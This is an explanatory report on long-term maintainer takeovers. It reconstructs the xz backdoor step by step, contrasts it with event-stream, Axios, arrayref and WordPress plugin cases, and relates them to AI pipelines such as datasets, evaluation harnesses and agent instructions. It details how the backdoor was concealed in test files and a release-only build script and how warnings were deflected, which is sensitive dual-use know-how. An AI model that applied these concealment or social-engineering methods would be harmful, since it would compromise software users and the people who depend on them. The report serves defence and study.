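# Long-Term Maintainer Takeovers, the xz Backdoor and the Security of AI Pipelines

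## Who maintains shared software and AI pipelines

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90 percent of modern applications contain some of it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also depend on it, and they share datasets, trained models and test software as well. Much of this shared work comes from people the companies have never met.

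Because of that openness, someone can join a project, do useful work for months or years, gain authority over it, and then use that authority against the project's users. This kind of long-term takeover, or long con, happened to xz, a compression library present in many Linux systems. Between 2021 and 2024, a person using the name Jia Tan became its co-maintainer and then shipped a backdoor in it, a hidden function that gives its author access or control under conditions the author chose. Understanding how this could happen requires knowing who is allowed to change shared software and who reviews the changes.

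### How a change reaches users

A maintainer decides which changes enter a shared software project and publishes its releases. For example, a programmer might find that a small open-source library, which is code that other programs use, crashes on certain files. The library's code is kept in a repository, which stores every past version and is often hosted on a site such as GitHub. Anyone can copy the repository and fix the copy. To get the fix into the original, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer can read, discuss, accept or refuse.

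Automatic tests usually run on a proposed change first. A maintainer then reads the change line by line, or skims it and trusts the tests, depending on the project and how busy the maintainer is. If the change looks right, the maintainer merges it, which makes it part of the official files. Regular contributors often have commit access, which is permission to change a project's files without another person's approval.

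Projects vary widely in how they grant commit access, according to Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects*. In the community around npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, developers long shared it freely, and a popular 2013 blog post advised giving it to anyone who sends a pull request. Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, is far stricter. Newcomers study a manual, work with a mentor and prove their identity to an existing maintainer in person.

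Users get a merged repair only when a maintainer makes a release, a numbered version packed into a file and published for download. Publishing usually needs a separate permission, so someone who can merge a repair may not be able to publish it. *Weekend at Bernie's* (2026), a survey of heavily used packages, describes finished repairs that sit in a repository while the only account able to publish is inactive. A release can also contain files that the repository does not, so a reviewer who has read every merged change may not have read everything users install. Build tools routinely add files to the package, and Przymus and Durieux call such differences normal. In the xz case, a crucial piece of the attack was only in the release package.

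Small libraries are usually installed as dependencies, meaning software that another program needs in order to work, and dependencies have dependencies of their own. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on xz, directly or indirectly. On Linux, a distribution's packagers take a project's release, sometimes patch it, and send it to users with the system's other updates. Registries for single programming languages, such as npm or Python's PyPI, have no equivalent role, so whoever controls a package's name there publishes directly to everyone who installs it. Some programs accept new versions automatically, which brings security fixes quickly but would bring a malicious release just as quickly.

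*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 meeting where staff from six US government agencies discussed what users of open-source software trust. The participants said that proprietary software users have to trust the vendor, while open-source users trust the code and the process that delivered it. For a small library, that process may be the judgment of one person working in their spare time.

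### What an AI system takes from others

An AI pipeline is the data, code, tests and instructions that an organization uses to build, check and run an AI system. Firms now assemble much of it from outside sources. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organizations. Its coverage is densest around the large model developers.

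*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects with documented use in production, enough to fill every role from collecting data to serving a finished model. The projects depend on another 11,508 packages, bringing the total to about 392 million lines of code. The dependencies contain nearly four times as much code as the projects themselves. The selection is illustrative and not an inventory of any real company's software, but it gives a fair idea of how much code an operator runs without having chosen it.

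A company building a coding assistant first needs enormous amounts of text. A common source is the web archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit with about 18 staff members and one family foundation as its main funder. The archive goes back to 2008, and the Mozilla Foundation (2024) ranks it among the most important sources of training data since OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have trained models on it.

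Common Crawl's staff run the crawler, but site owners write the pages and can edit them at any time without submitting the changes for review. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an outside data source can change without notice or a new version number, so the change passes unnoticed into the next dataset unless someone recorded the state of the source at the time.

The company will probably add smaller datasets, for example from Hugging Face, a site where people publish models and data. The account that owns a dataset there controls its contents. Provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was produced, is limited. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) covers 2,406 datasets, of which only 68 had information linking them to the datasets they came from or contributed to.

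The next stage is training, which adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training software such as the PyTorch framework is open source, and changes to it go through pull request, review and release. Only a few organizations train large models from scratch because it costs so much. Many others download a finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Hugging Face holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), and has come to resemble a software registry, with each publisher controlling its own models.

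A reviewer can read a script and work out what it does, but, as Cesarano and Monperrus stress, nobody can do the same with a file of weights, because the model's behavior lies in numbers produced by training rather than in written logic. Retraining the model doesn't reliably verify it either. Two runs of the same training on the same machines give different weights, so a mismatch between an official model and an outsider's copy doesn't prove tampering.

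Before releasing the model, the company tests it with an evaluation harness, software that gives a model test questions, collects its answers and scores them. The scores help the company decide which version to release. One widely used harness, LM Evaluation Harness, belongs to EleutherAI, an open research group. Outsiders may propose changes by pull request. EleutherAI asks them to run automatic checks and, the first time, to sign a contributor agreement (*Contributing to LM Evaluation Harness*). The author list of the May 2026 release includes people from universities and companies as well as several who appear only under account names, which is ordinary in open source (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*).

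Review of the harness is common but not universal. An automatic security rating from August 2025, reproduced in the ecosyste.ms catalogue, found approving reviews for 22 of the 30 sets of changes it examined. The other eight are not evidence of wrongdoing, since commit access exists to let trusted people make changes without asking. Stanford's HELM, another evaluation package, is in maintenance mode. CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* limits contributions to things like significant bug fixes and notable new tests, and requires contributors to wait for a maintainer's reply before they open a pull request.

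Finally, the company turns the model into an agent, a system that can act, for instance by editing files or running commands. The agent takes guidance from text called agent instructions, such as the company's system prompt, rule files inside a software project, reusable "skills" and the descriptions of outside tools. The company controls its own system prompt, but a project's maintainers control the rule files in a shared repository, and a tool's supplier controls its description. All of these instructions are plain text, which is easy to read and edit.

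Companies have started to treat such material as part of their supply chain. Participants at an industry meeting discussed keeping provenance records for models, datasets, fine-tuning and agents' actions, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026). Some of the participating organizations block or tightly limit tools that let an AI system pull in code or documents from internal stores.

Attackers can use AI software for conventional ends. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI models. The release stole cloud credentials and other secrets. A behavior change is a shift in what a model or agent tends to do. Unlike the LiteLLM attack, it might come from altered data or an altered instruction, without any malicious code.

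### Why so much rests on so few

Large AI projects have staff, sponsors or at least many contributors, but the packages they depend on often have none of these. Open Source Security (2025), a blog, found that about half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month had a single maintainer. Cesarano and Monperrus counted packages and lines of code, not maintainers, so their study does not show how many of the 11,508 packages have only one, though the number is probably not small.

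A programmer solves a problem, publishes the solution and moves on to other work, while the package spreads through other people's dependencies. Users pay nothing, and most never learn the author's name. A finished forty-line utility hardly needs a team. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports that 60 percent of maintainers are unpaid, based on a mid-2024 survey with more than 400 respondents.

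Important software does not always attract help. Ingress NGINX directs web traffic to programs that run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many servers. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026) estimates that about half of cloud native environments relied on it. One or two people maintained it in their free time and repeatedly asked for help. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) reports that even the news of a planned shutdown brought in no new helpers, and the project set March 2026 as its end date. Some readers proposed paying the maintainers. One maintainer, James Strong (2025), replied that they were short of time and energy, not money, and that neither of them did the work as part of a day job.

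Most projects lose their maintainer without such a formal farewell. *Weekend at Bernie's* sorts 5,874 repositories behind the most critical packages by whether anyone still responds to messages. Of these, 48.8 percent were active and 12.1 percent were dead, meaning that the owner had archived the repository or that nobody with authority had responded to a year of reports and proposals. The rest were dormant or had received no messages that would show whether anyone was still responding. Many of the dead packages are tiny and may never need another change. Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues found in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* that only 18 percent of the projects exposed to an abandoned dependency removed it.

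Maintainers who step down are sometimes replaced. In *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer*, Nick Wellnhofer gave up libxml2, a library that reads the common data format XML, and left it "more or less unmaintained for now". He had been spending several hours a week on security issues as an unpaid volunteer, and LWN, a Linux news site, could find only about $11,000 in donations to the project. In the same thread, a developer who had already taken over a sister library offered to step in. By December 2025, two new developers had taken over libxml2, according to Hackaday's *libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained* (2025).

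In its early stages, a hostile handover would look like a healthy one. A tired maintainer needs help, a capable person offers it, and refusing would leave users worse off. The maintainer can't tell from a good pull request why its author wrote it. Dominic Tarr, an npm developer, gave a stranger control of a package and later learned that the stranger had meant harm. He told Increment that "it looked like someone who was actually trying to help me".

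An AI pipeline takes in work from strangers at nearly every step, and some of that work affects how the finished system behaves. Could a patient contributor change that behavior through shared data, evaluation software or instructions, and what would catch the change before it reached users?

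## The xz backdoor, step by step

The takeover of xz lasted two years and five months. Almost all of it happened on a public mailing list and on GitHub, so outsiders can trace it nearly day by day. The programmer Russ Cox compiled the standard chronology, *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), within three days of the disclosure.

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008. Linux developers came to use it for many things, including compressing images of the Linux kernel. Collin continued to maintain the software as a hobby. Przymus and Durieux describe a quiet project with a single developer and around ten active people in its chat channel.

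### A helpful newcomer

Someone opened the GitHub account JiaT75 on 26 January 2021, according to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky. On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent a first patch, a proposed change sent by email, to the xz mailing list. It added a small settings file for text editors. A second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which anyone can repeat from the same source to get an identical file. More patches followed, and they seem fine to Cox even in retrospect. Collin merged the first of Jia Tan's commits on 7 February 2022.

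Securelist counts more than 500 patches from Jia Tan's account across several GitHub projects, going back to early 2022. Anyone who looked up the name would have found a busy and rather ordinary developer.

In late April 2022 a person called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting. Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's other patches. On 19 May a second person, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow. He wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him off the list and might have a bigger role in the future, because Collin's own resources were too limited.

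The complaints got harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer and that Collin had lost interest. Collin answered the next day that he hadn't, but that his ability to care had been limited, mostly by long-term mental health issues, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". On 14 June Kumar asked Collin why he was waiting to change maintainer. A week later Ens wrote that he was sorry about Collin's mental health, told him to be aware of his limits, and suggested handing over one of the two versions. Kumar then publicly asked Jia Tan why Jia Tan couldn't commit the patch directly. On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

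Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets, false identities used to pose as independent people. Cox recounts the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses in the case appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Securelist points to similar naming schemes in the addresses and similar mistakes in the English. Przymus and Durieux found that eight new people joined the mailing list during this phase, six of whom were active only then. But they found no direct link between the accounts, so the evidence for sockpuppets is circumstantial.

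It's also hard to say how much the pressure mattered. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages arrived. He was overworked and had a competent helper. The emails may have hurried a decision he was already close to making.

### From co-maintainer to attacker

Over the following months Jia Tan started answering questions on the list with some authority, and in September announced plans for version 5.4.0. On 30 November 2022 Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that reached both him and Jia Tan. The project moved to GitHub in December. Przymus and Durieux report that Jia Tan set up the repository and used the move to become the default contact for reports. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly, which is the first clear evidence of commit access.

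Collin built his last release before the attack, version 5.4.1, on 11 January 2023. Jia Tan built the next one, 5.4.2, on 18 March. This is Jia Tan's first release in Cox's version-by-version chronology, but Przymus and Durieux date the first to December 2022.

Two days after that release, Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz to receive its reports on xz. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs malformed input. In June 2023 a newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed a small speed improvement that the backdoor would later depend on. Collin reworked it and Jia Tan merged it. In July Jia Tan turned off the feature behind that improvement in the OSS-Fuzz tests, saying it clashed with one of the testing tools. Cox acknowledges that this change may have been innocent.

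In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub as well. Collin reviewed all of Jia Tan's commits after the attack and published his notes on the site of Tukaani, the project that develops xz. He identifies a commit from that January as the first to prepare for the backdoor. Jia Tan added the main hidden files on 23 February and published version 5.6.0, the first backdoored release, a day later. Version 5.6.1, with an updated backdoor, came out on 9 March.

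### Why a compression library could affect remote login

Administrators usually log in to a remote Linux server through OpenSSH, whose server program, sshd, checks each user's key or password. Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modified sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it was ready. To do this, they used a systemd library that loaded liblzma, the library part of xz, which OpenSSH doesn't otherwise use.

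A library's code runs inside the program that loads it, with the same privileges. The modification therefore put Collin's compression code inside sshd, the program that decides who may log in, although sshd had nothing to compress.

The backdoor also relied on Jansen's contribution, which used a feature called ifunc. This feature lets a library choose the fastest version of a function for a particular processor while a program is starting up. The hidden code ran during startup and inserted itself into the part of sshd that checks login keys. Anyone with a particular secret key could then run commands on the machine without logging in. Other users could still log in normally, but slightly more slowly.

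Jia Tan still had to put this code in a public repository without anyone recognizing it, and the test files were a good place to hide it. A compression library needs sample files for testing, including deliberately damaged ones, and reviewers can't read them like program text. According to notes in that folder written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of the files by hand, byte by byte, so there was no more readable source to inspect. The new files were also used in testing, since Collin notes that the test script automatically picks up every file in the folder. Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, thought at first that no test used them.

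The files were harmless on their own. A modified build script extracted the hidden code and added it to the library. Jia Tan put this script only in the release archive, so someone who built xz from the repository got a clean library. The script attracted no attention among the archive's usual extra build files. A reproducible build from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor too. The script added the hidden code only when someone was building a package for Debian, Red Hat or a related distribution. Freund suspected that this condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

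According to Collin's (2024) statement on the project's site, Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored archives and had access only to what was on GitHub. Collin, who refers to himself in the statement by his account name, Larhzu, kept control of the main website and the project's older repositories throughout.

### Eight commits

Przymus and Durieux studied what Jia Tan had been doing the rest of the time. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events such as comments and reviews, and 307 mailing list messages. They labeled the interactions by hand and used software to sort the changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations.

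Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. The number seems to come from Collin's own audit, since he gives the same figure in his statement for the commits he would have had to drop to purge the malicious files. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), by the developer Alejandro Colomar, counts 690 commits with Jia Tan as author. Some of those are copies of one change on different branches, but the malicious share was on the order of one percent.

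Most of the lines that Jia Tan changed were documentation and translations, which kept the account active and got little scrutiny. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan used machine translation, because few people know that many languages. Jia Tan concentrated on code in 2022, maintenance in 2023, and code again in early 2024. Jia Tan also took over the release announcements and most of the replies to users.

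In his notes on Jia Tan's commits, Collin marks one after another "OK". Others have typos, a memory leak or clumsy code that he later tidied up. He found some additions useless but accepted them because Jia Tan kept insisting. Collin himself had asked for two of the most complex changes of February 2024, and he still considers them good. He read the work and argued about it, so inattention alone doesn't explain why he missed the backdoor.

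Przymus and Durieux mention rapid changes in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project as possible warning signs, but concede that an enthusiastic and skilled volunteer would often look the same. They also studied a single attack after its outcome was known, so their data are more useful for describing Jia Tan than for identifying the next attacker.

### Warnings that had an explanation

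The first backdoored release, version 5.6.0, began causing crashes on Gentoo, another Linux distribution, the day it came out. Gentoo's sshd doesn't load liblzma, and Cox attributes the crashes to a genuine bug in the new ifunc code.

On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors, began reporting errors in Red Hat's distributions. The errors came from the backdoor's entry point. By then xz also had a real bug in the same area, which made an innocent explanation easy to believe. Jia Tan fixed that bug on 5 March. On 8 March, Jia Tan made a change described as a fix for the Valgrind errors, but Cox calls it a misdirection. The actual fix came a day later in an update to two of the test files. According to the update's description, Jia Tan had generated the original files from random data and was replacing them with versions that would be easier to recreate.

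The Valgrind errors then became a reason to install the next backdoored version. On 25 March Hans Jansen, who had been silent since the previous summer, asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Two unknown accounts backed the request the next day, and one wrote that Valgrind output was making tests fail. A Debian contributor objected to outsiders uploading such a large update and asked whether the package's usual maintainer was still active. One of the accounts replied that fixing the errors mattered more than a policy debate. Debian adopted the new version on 27 March, and on 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

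Jia Tan's standing was still rising at this point. On 20 March, Collin had proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the xz code in the Linux kernel. Cox sees no sign that Collin acted in bad faith.

Meanwhile, on 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a series of changes to reduce the library's dependencies. The proposal was unrelated to the backdoor, and systemd's maintainers merged it on 5 March. Once distributions had adopted a version of systemd with this change, sshd would no longer have loaded the backdoor.

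The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that Jia Tan saw this coming and sped up. That's possible, since the developers had mentioned the plan in public in late January. But Collin also dates the first preparatory commit to January, and Przymus and Durieux suggest instead that Jia Tan was aiming for upcoming Red Hat and Debian releases. Jia Tan was certainly in a hurry to get the new version adopted, and began emailing a Fedora packager about it three days after releasing 5.6.0.

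### How Andres Freund found it

Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he explained that he was measuring a very small difference in database speed and needed a completely idle machine, but sshd kept using short bursts of processor time. Automated scanners were trying to log in over the internet, which is normal, but the failed attempts should have used almost no processor time.

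He ran a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. Much of the time was going to code in liblzma that had no function name attached. In an LWN comment (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*), he wrote that he then remembered an odd Valgrind complaint from his automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier.

Processor use made Freund suspicious, and only then did he measure the half-second login delay that many accounts say he noticed. In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he timed a failed login at about 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. He then used the delay to check quickly whether the backdoor was active, because the backdoor stayed dormant when he started sshd by hand and sometimes vanished when he rebuilt the library.

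At first he blamed Debian, since a build from xz's own repository was clean. He changed his mind when he found the altered script in the archive that xz had published. On 28 March 2024 he privately alerted Debian and a mailing list for the distributions' security teams. He didn't report it to the xz project, because someone there appeared to be responsible. He issued a public warning the next day.

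Freund wrote on LWN that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". He told the podcast that the bursts might not have stood out on a machine with a web browser open. To get steadier measurements, he had also switched off a feature that briefly raises the processor's speed, and this made each burst last longer.

### How far it spread

The backdoored versions mostly reached previews meant for developers and testers: Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora Rawhide and the Fedora Linux 40 beta. Arch Linux also carried 5.6.1, but its sshd doesn't load liblzma. Debian went back to an older version of xz on 28 March and two days later halted its build machines to reinstall them. Canonical delayed an Ubuntu beta by a week and rebuilt all of its packages.

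Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. This is only moderately reassuring, since the backdoor was built for the holder of one secret key and nobody was looking for it before late March. In August 2025, the security company Binarly still found it in at least 35 ready-made system images on Docker Hub, a public download site. Some were Debian's own images, which its developers left up as historical development builds that nobody should be running.

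GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts after the disclosure and restored Collin's on 2 April. He found no malicious content in the project's other repositories and published clean releases of xz on 29 May 2024. Przymus and Durieux report that xz has since become more active than before Jia Tan arrived, and that a long-term contributor has become its second maintainer.

### What remains unknown

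Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. Freund considered whether someone had broken into an honest maintainer's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on various mailing lists.

The time zones recorded in the commits are weak evidence of where Jia Tan lived, because the zone comes from a setting on the author's own computer. Colomar found that 676 of the 690 commits carried the zone UTC+8, which covers China and several nearby places. The other 14 had zones used in eastern Europe and the Middle East, and he speculated about trips to an intelligence agency. Hess (2024) replied in the same thread that many of those 14 had gone through Collin, who lives in Finland, and probably carried his time zone. Two days later Colomar withdrew the most recent of his clues as "a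 red herring" and concluded that all of Jia Tan's own actions had been in UTC+8.

According to Securelist, the malicious commits of February and March 2024 were made well outside the Jia Tan account's usual working hours. A second person may have been using the account, or Jia Tan may just have been rushed.

Securelist also leaves open three possibilities: a small team ran the whole operation, one person ran it under several names, or Jia Tan was an honest maintainer whom others manipulated in early 2024. The last explanation is unlikely, though not impossible, because both the 2022 complaints and the lack of any other trace of the people who made them would have to be coincidences. Jansen's role is also unclear. Przymus and Durieux could not tell whether the speed improvement was part of the plan or a genuine contribution that Jia Tan exploited, although Jansen's return in March 2024 to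 promote the backdoored version makes the innocent explanation harder to accept.

In late February 2024 Jia Tan used a stray character to disable the build's check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. The purpose of this change is unknown. Landlock protects the xz command, not the library that sshd loaded, and Cox suspects that Jia Tan was preparing something else.

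Many commentators assumed that a government was behind the attack, mainly because it took patience and skill. But a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that there was no indication yet whether a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible. Later, in the Australian outlet The Nightly, King's *Chinese Government official’s son gloats about multi-year hack targeting Australian intelligence agencies* described chat messages in which an unnamed man claimed to have led the operation with two partners. His claim remains unconfirmed. He wrote the messages within 48 hours of Freund's warning, when the main facts were already public, and nothing King quotes would have required inside knowledge.

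More than two years after the disclosure, Mastronardi (2026) writes in *Half a Second*, a self-published book about the case, that the operator has never been identified. Collin has promised his own article on how the backdoor got into the releases. He writes on the project's site that it is taking much longer than he expected and declines to say when it will be ready.

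## What counts as a long-term takeover

The xz backdoor was a supply chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a program's users by tampering with something the program depends on. Most supply chain attacks involve neither patience nor useful work. A long-term takeover is a narrower kind that meets four conditions:

- The people in charge of a project willingly grant the attacker authority over it.
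- The attacker earns that authority by doing real work for the project.
- The attacker hides the hostile aim while trust grows.
- The attacker then uses the authority against the project's users.

Many ordinary defenses don't work against a long-term takeover. Strong passwords and login alerts keep strangers out, but this attacker logs in under their own account, with access the maintainer gave them. Reviewing the early contributions doesn't help much either, because they're genuine, as Jia Tan's seem to have been.

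Honest contributors take the same path to authority. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, describe how accounts, even anonymous ones, gain trust through continued good work and may then become maintainers. They classify 107 ways of getting malicious code into open-source software, and group manipulating a maintainer with stealing the maintainer's account and breaking into the maintainer's computer, since all three let an attacker act as a maintainer. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) separates account takeover from ownership transfer, in which an attacker shows enthusiasm for looking after a popular abandoned package, which takes much less work than writing hundreds of patches, as Jia Tan did.

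### Neighboring kinds of attack

An account hijack is not a long-term takeover, because the maintainer does not willingly give the attacker access. On 20 August 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of three packages for the programming language Rust. Goregaokar (2026), in *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, wrote for Rust's security team that the maintainer was probably not acting maliciously and that someone had likely compromised the maintainer's computer or credentials. The team deleted the malicious versions after 86 to 107 minutes. One of the packages, arrayref, was ten years old, and its maintainer, not the attacker, had done the work that made people trust it.

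The same attack involved a look-alike package, which is malicious software published under a name close to a familiar one. The altered arrayref pulled in a package called proc-macro1. According to Wiz's *arrayref and other rust crates hijacked in supply chain attack*, the name imitates proc-macro2, and a new account had published the package earlier that morning. Because anyone can publish under an unused name, the attacker needed no authority over the real proc-macro2 and no trust from its maintainers.

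Attackers can also break into the system that builds and publishes a project's releases. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes an October case that began with a leaked key nobody had revoked. The attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens, which are credentials that let software act on someone's behalf. Without having earned or been granted any authority, they then hijacked a release pipeline and published a malicious package on PyPI.

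Jia Tan also hid a crucial piece of the xz backdoor in a release archive, but had permission to make that archive. The kind of attack therefore depends on how the attacker got the power to insert malicious code, not on where the code enters the project.

The hardest case to distinguish from a planned takeover is an honest insider who later turns malicious. *DevPhish* (2024), a survey of attacks that deceive developers, mentions a maintainer of the library node-ipc who released a malicious version for political reasons. The maintainer had real authority and had done real work, but nothing suggests a hostile plan while they were building trust. Ladisa and colleagues exclude insiders from their taxonomy. A later taxonomy, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), includes "protestware" and lists it separately from manipulation and account theft.

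In both cases, outsiders see someone contribute for years and then ship something harmful. Only evidence of earlier intent distinguishes the two. For xz, that evidence is mainly the probable sockpuppet accounts that appeared in 2022, months before Jia Tan had commit access. If those accounts belonged to real people with no connection to Jia Tan, then Jia Tan might have started out honest and turned malicious later.

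### How much work is enough

Real work is a matter of degree, and the npm package event-stream is a useful test case. *DevPhish* puts it at 1.9 million downloads a week. Dominic Tarr had written it for fun years before and no longer used it when a stranger using the name right9ctrl emailed him in the late summer of 2018 and offered to maintain it. Tarr gave the stranger the right to publish new versions.

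In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), posted as dominictarr, Tarr pointed out that he had shared publishing rights with other people before. He also said he had lost interest in the project. Once a project stops being fun, he wrote, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package".

*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* reports that right9ctrl next made six harmless commits, which updated dependencies, improved the examples, edited the documentation, removed a stray space and made a release. On 9 September right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a new package called flatmap-stream. A malicious version of that package appeared on 5 October.

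According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the malicious code had no effect unless it ran in the build process of Copay, a bitcoin wallet app. There it altered the app to steal the private keys of people who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. Copay first said that no affected version had reached the public, then confirmed that several had. The attack was discovered after the code's call to an outdated function produced an unexpected warning in another project. npm removed the code on 26 November, eleven weeks after right9ctrl had added the dependency.

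Accounts of the case disagree about whether right9ctrl did any work before getting control. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, from a foundation that supports cloud software, describes a series of meaningful contributions that gradually won Tarr's trust. The *Systematic Analysis* places the commits after the handover. That order fits what Tarr, who made the decision, wrote when the attack came out. If that order is right, the commits can't be why Tarr handed over control.

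An offer of help seems to have been enough. OpenSourceMalware's *The Social Engineering Playbook Attackers Use to Target OSS Maintainers* reports that right9ctrl searched the project's old discussions, found a feature Tarr had once welcomed, and proposed to add it.

The event-stream case had a willing grant of access, a hidden aim and an attack on users, but the attacker did very little work on the project first. OpenSourceMalware calls it a compressed version of the approach used on xz, which is a fair description of the deception. The difference in prior work matters for defense, though. A rule that newcomers must contribute for six months before they can publish would probably have stopped right9ctrl, but it wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who sent patches for fourteen months before merging any changes directly.

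### Deceiving a maintainer without joining the project

The March 2026 attack on Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, took at least as much social skill as the event-stream attack, but the attackers used it for a different purpose. Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published an account of the attack, and *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduced much of it on a security mailing list.

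About two weeks before the malicious release, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. The attackers invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, channels where people seemed to share its LinkedIn posts, and profiles for its staff and for other open-source maintainers. They then scheduled a video meeting, which several people appeared to attend. During the call, Saayman saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it had to do with the meeting software and installed the update.

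The update was a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control a computer. It stole the credentials the attackers needed to publish, according to Willison (2026) in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*. Willison adds that he often has to install meeting software at the last minute and clicks "yes" to everything to avoid being late.

The first malicious version of Axios appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and a second followed about forty minutes later. Users soon reported the problem on GitHub, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another Axios developer noticed, alerted the community and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

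The attackers prepared for two weeks, but they did no real work on Axios and gained no standing in the project. Saayman trusted the people in the meeting as business contacts, not as contributors, and he never decided to let them publish the package. The attack therefore counts as an account hijack with unusually elaborate preparation, not as a long-term takeover.

Other maintainers soon described similar approaches. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* attributes the Axios attack to North Korean hackers and reports that the same campaign targeted many other developers, especially in the npm community. The attackers posed as company representatives, recruiters or podcast hosts. A maintainer of Mocha, a testing tool, downloaded malware from a fake streaming platform. The attackers also targeted the creators of two other widely used packages,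 dotenv and Lodash.

By September the Rust community was facing the same method. Harvey (2026) warned in *Be alert*, on behalf of the team behind Rust's package registry, that attackers were targeting Rust team members and the owners of popular packages. The attackers proposed a video call about a job, project or contract, and during the call they tried to get the target to run a command or install something, such as a supposedly missing audio component. New company profiles with plausible LinkedIn pages helped the attackers pass a quick check.

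In the warning, Harvey names no victims and no malicious release from this campaign. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls* that the techniques match those of North Korean groups, but that any link to earlier attacks on Rust is unclear.

Such attacks are far more common in the public record than long cons. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (Valsorda, 2025) collected 18 cases and examined how each attacker first got in. Five began with phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their credentials. Another five exploited automated jobs that run with special permissions when a stranger opens a pull request or comments on one. Someone clearly handed control to the attacker in only two cases, xz and the web service polyfill.io, and the polyfill.io attacker had paid for it. A third case might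 have been a handover or a stolen credential.

Even that small number changed in April 2026, when Valsorda corrected an entry that he had blamed on a handover but that turned out to involve an automated job. His survey also leaves out packages that were malicious from the start, so it can't show how common look-alikes are.

A count of known attacks probably understates how common long cons are. Users noticed the Axios attack within an hour because the malicious versions did something visible. In a long con, the attacker builds trust through ordinary, useful contributions, so the attack would be counted only after the attacker had used the resulting authority and someone had noticed.

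### Buying a project

Attackers can also legally buy authority over software from a willing owner. In early 2025 a buyer acquired Essential Plugin, a business with more than 30 plugins for the website software WordPress. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) puts the plugins' combined installations at 400,000.

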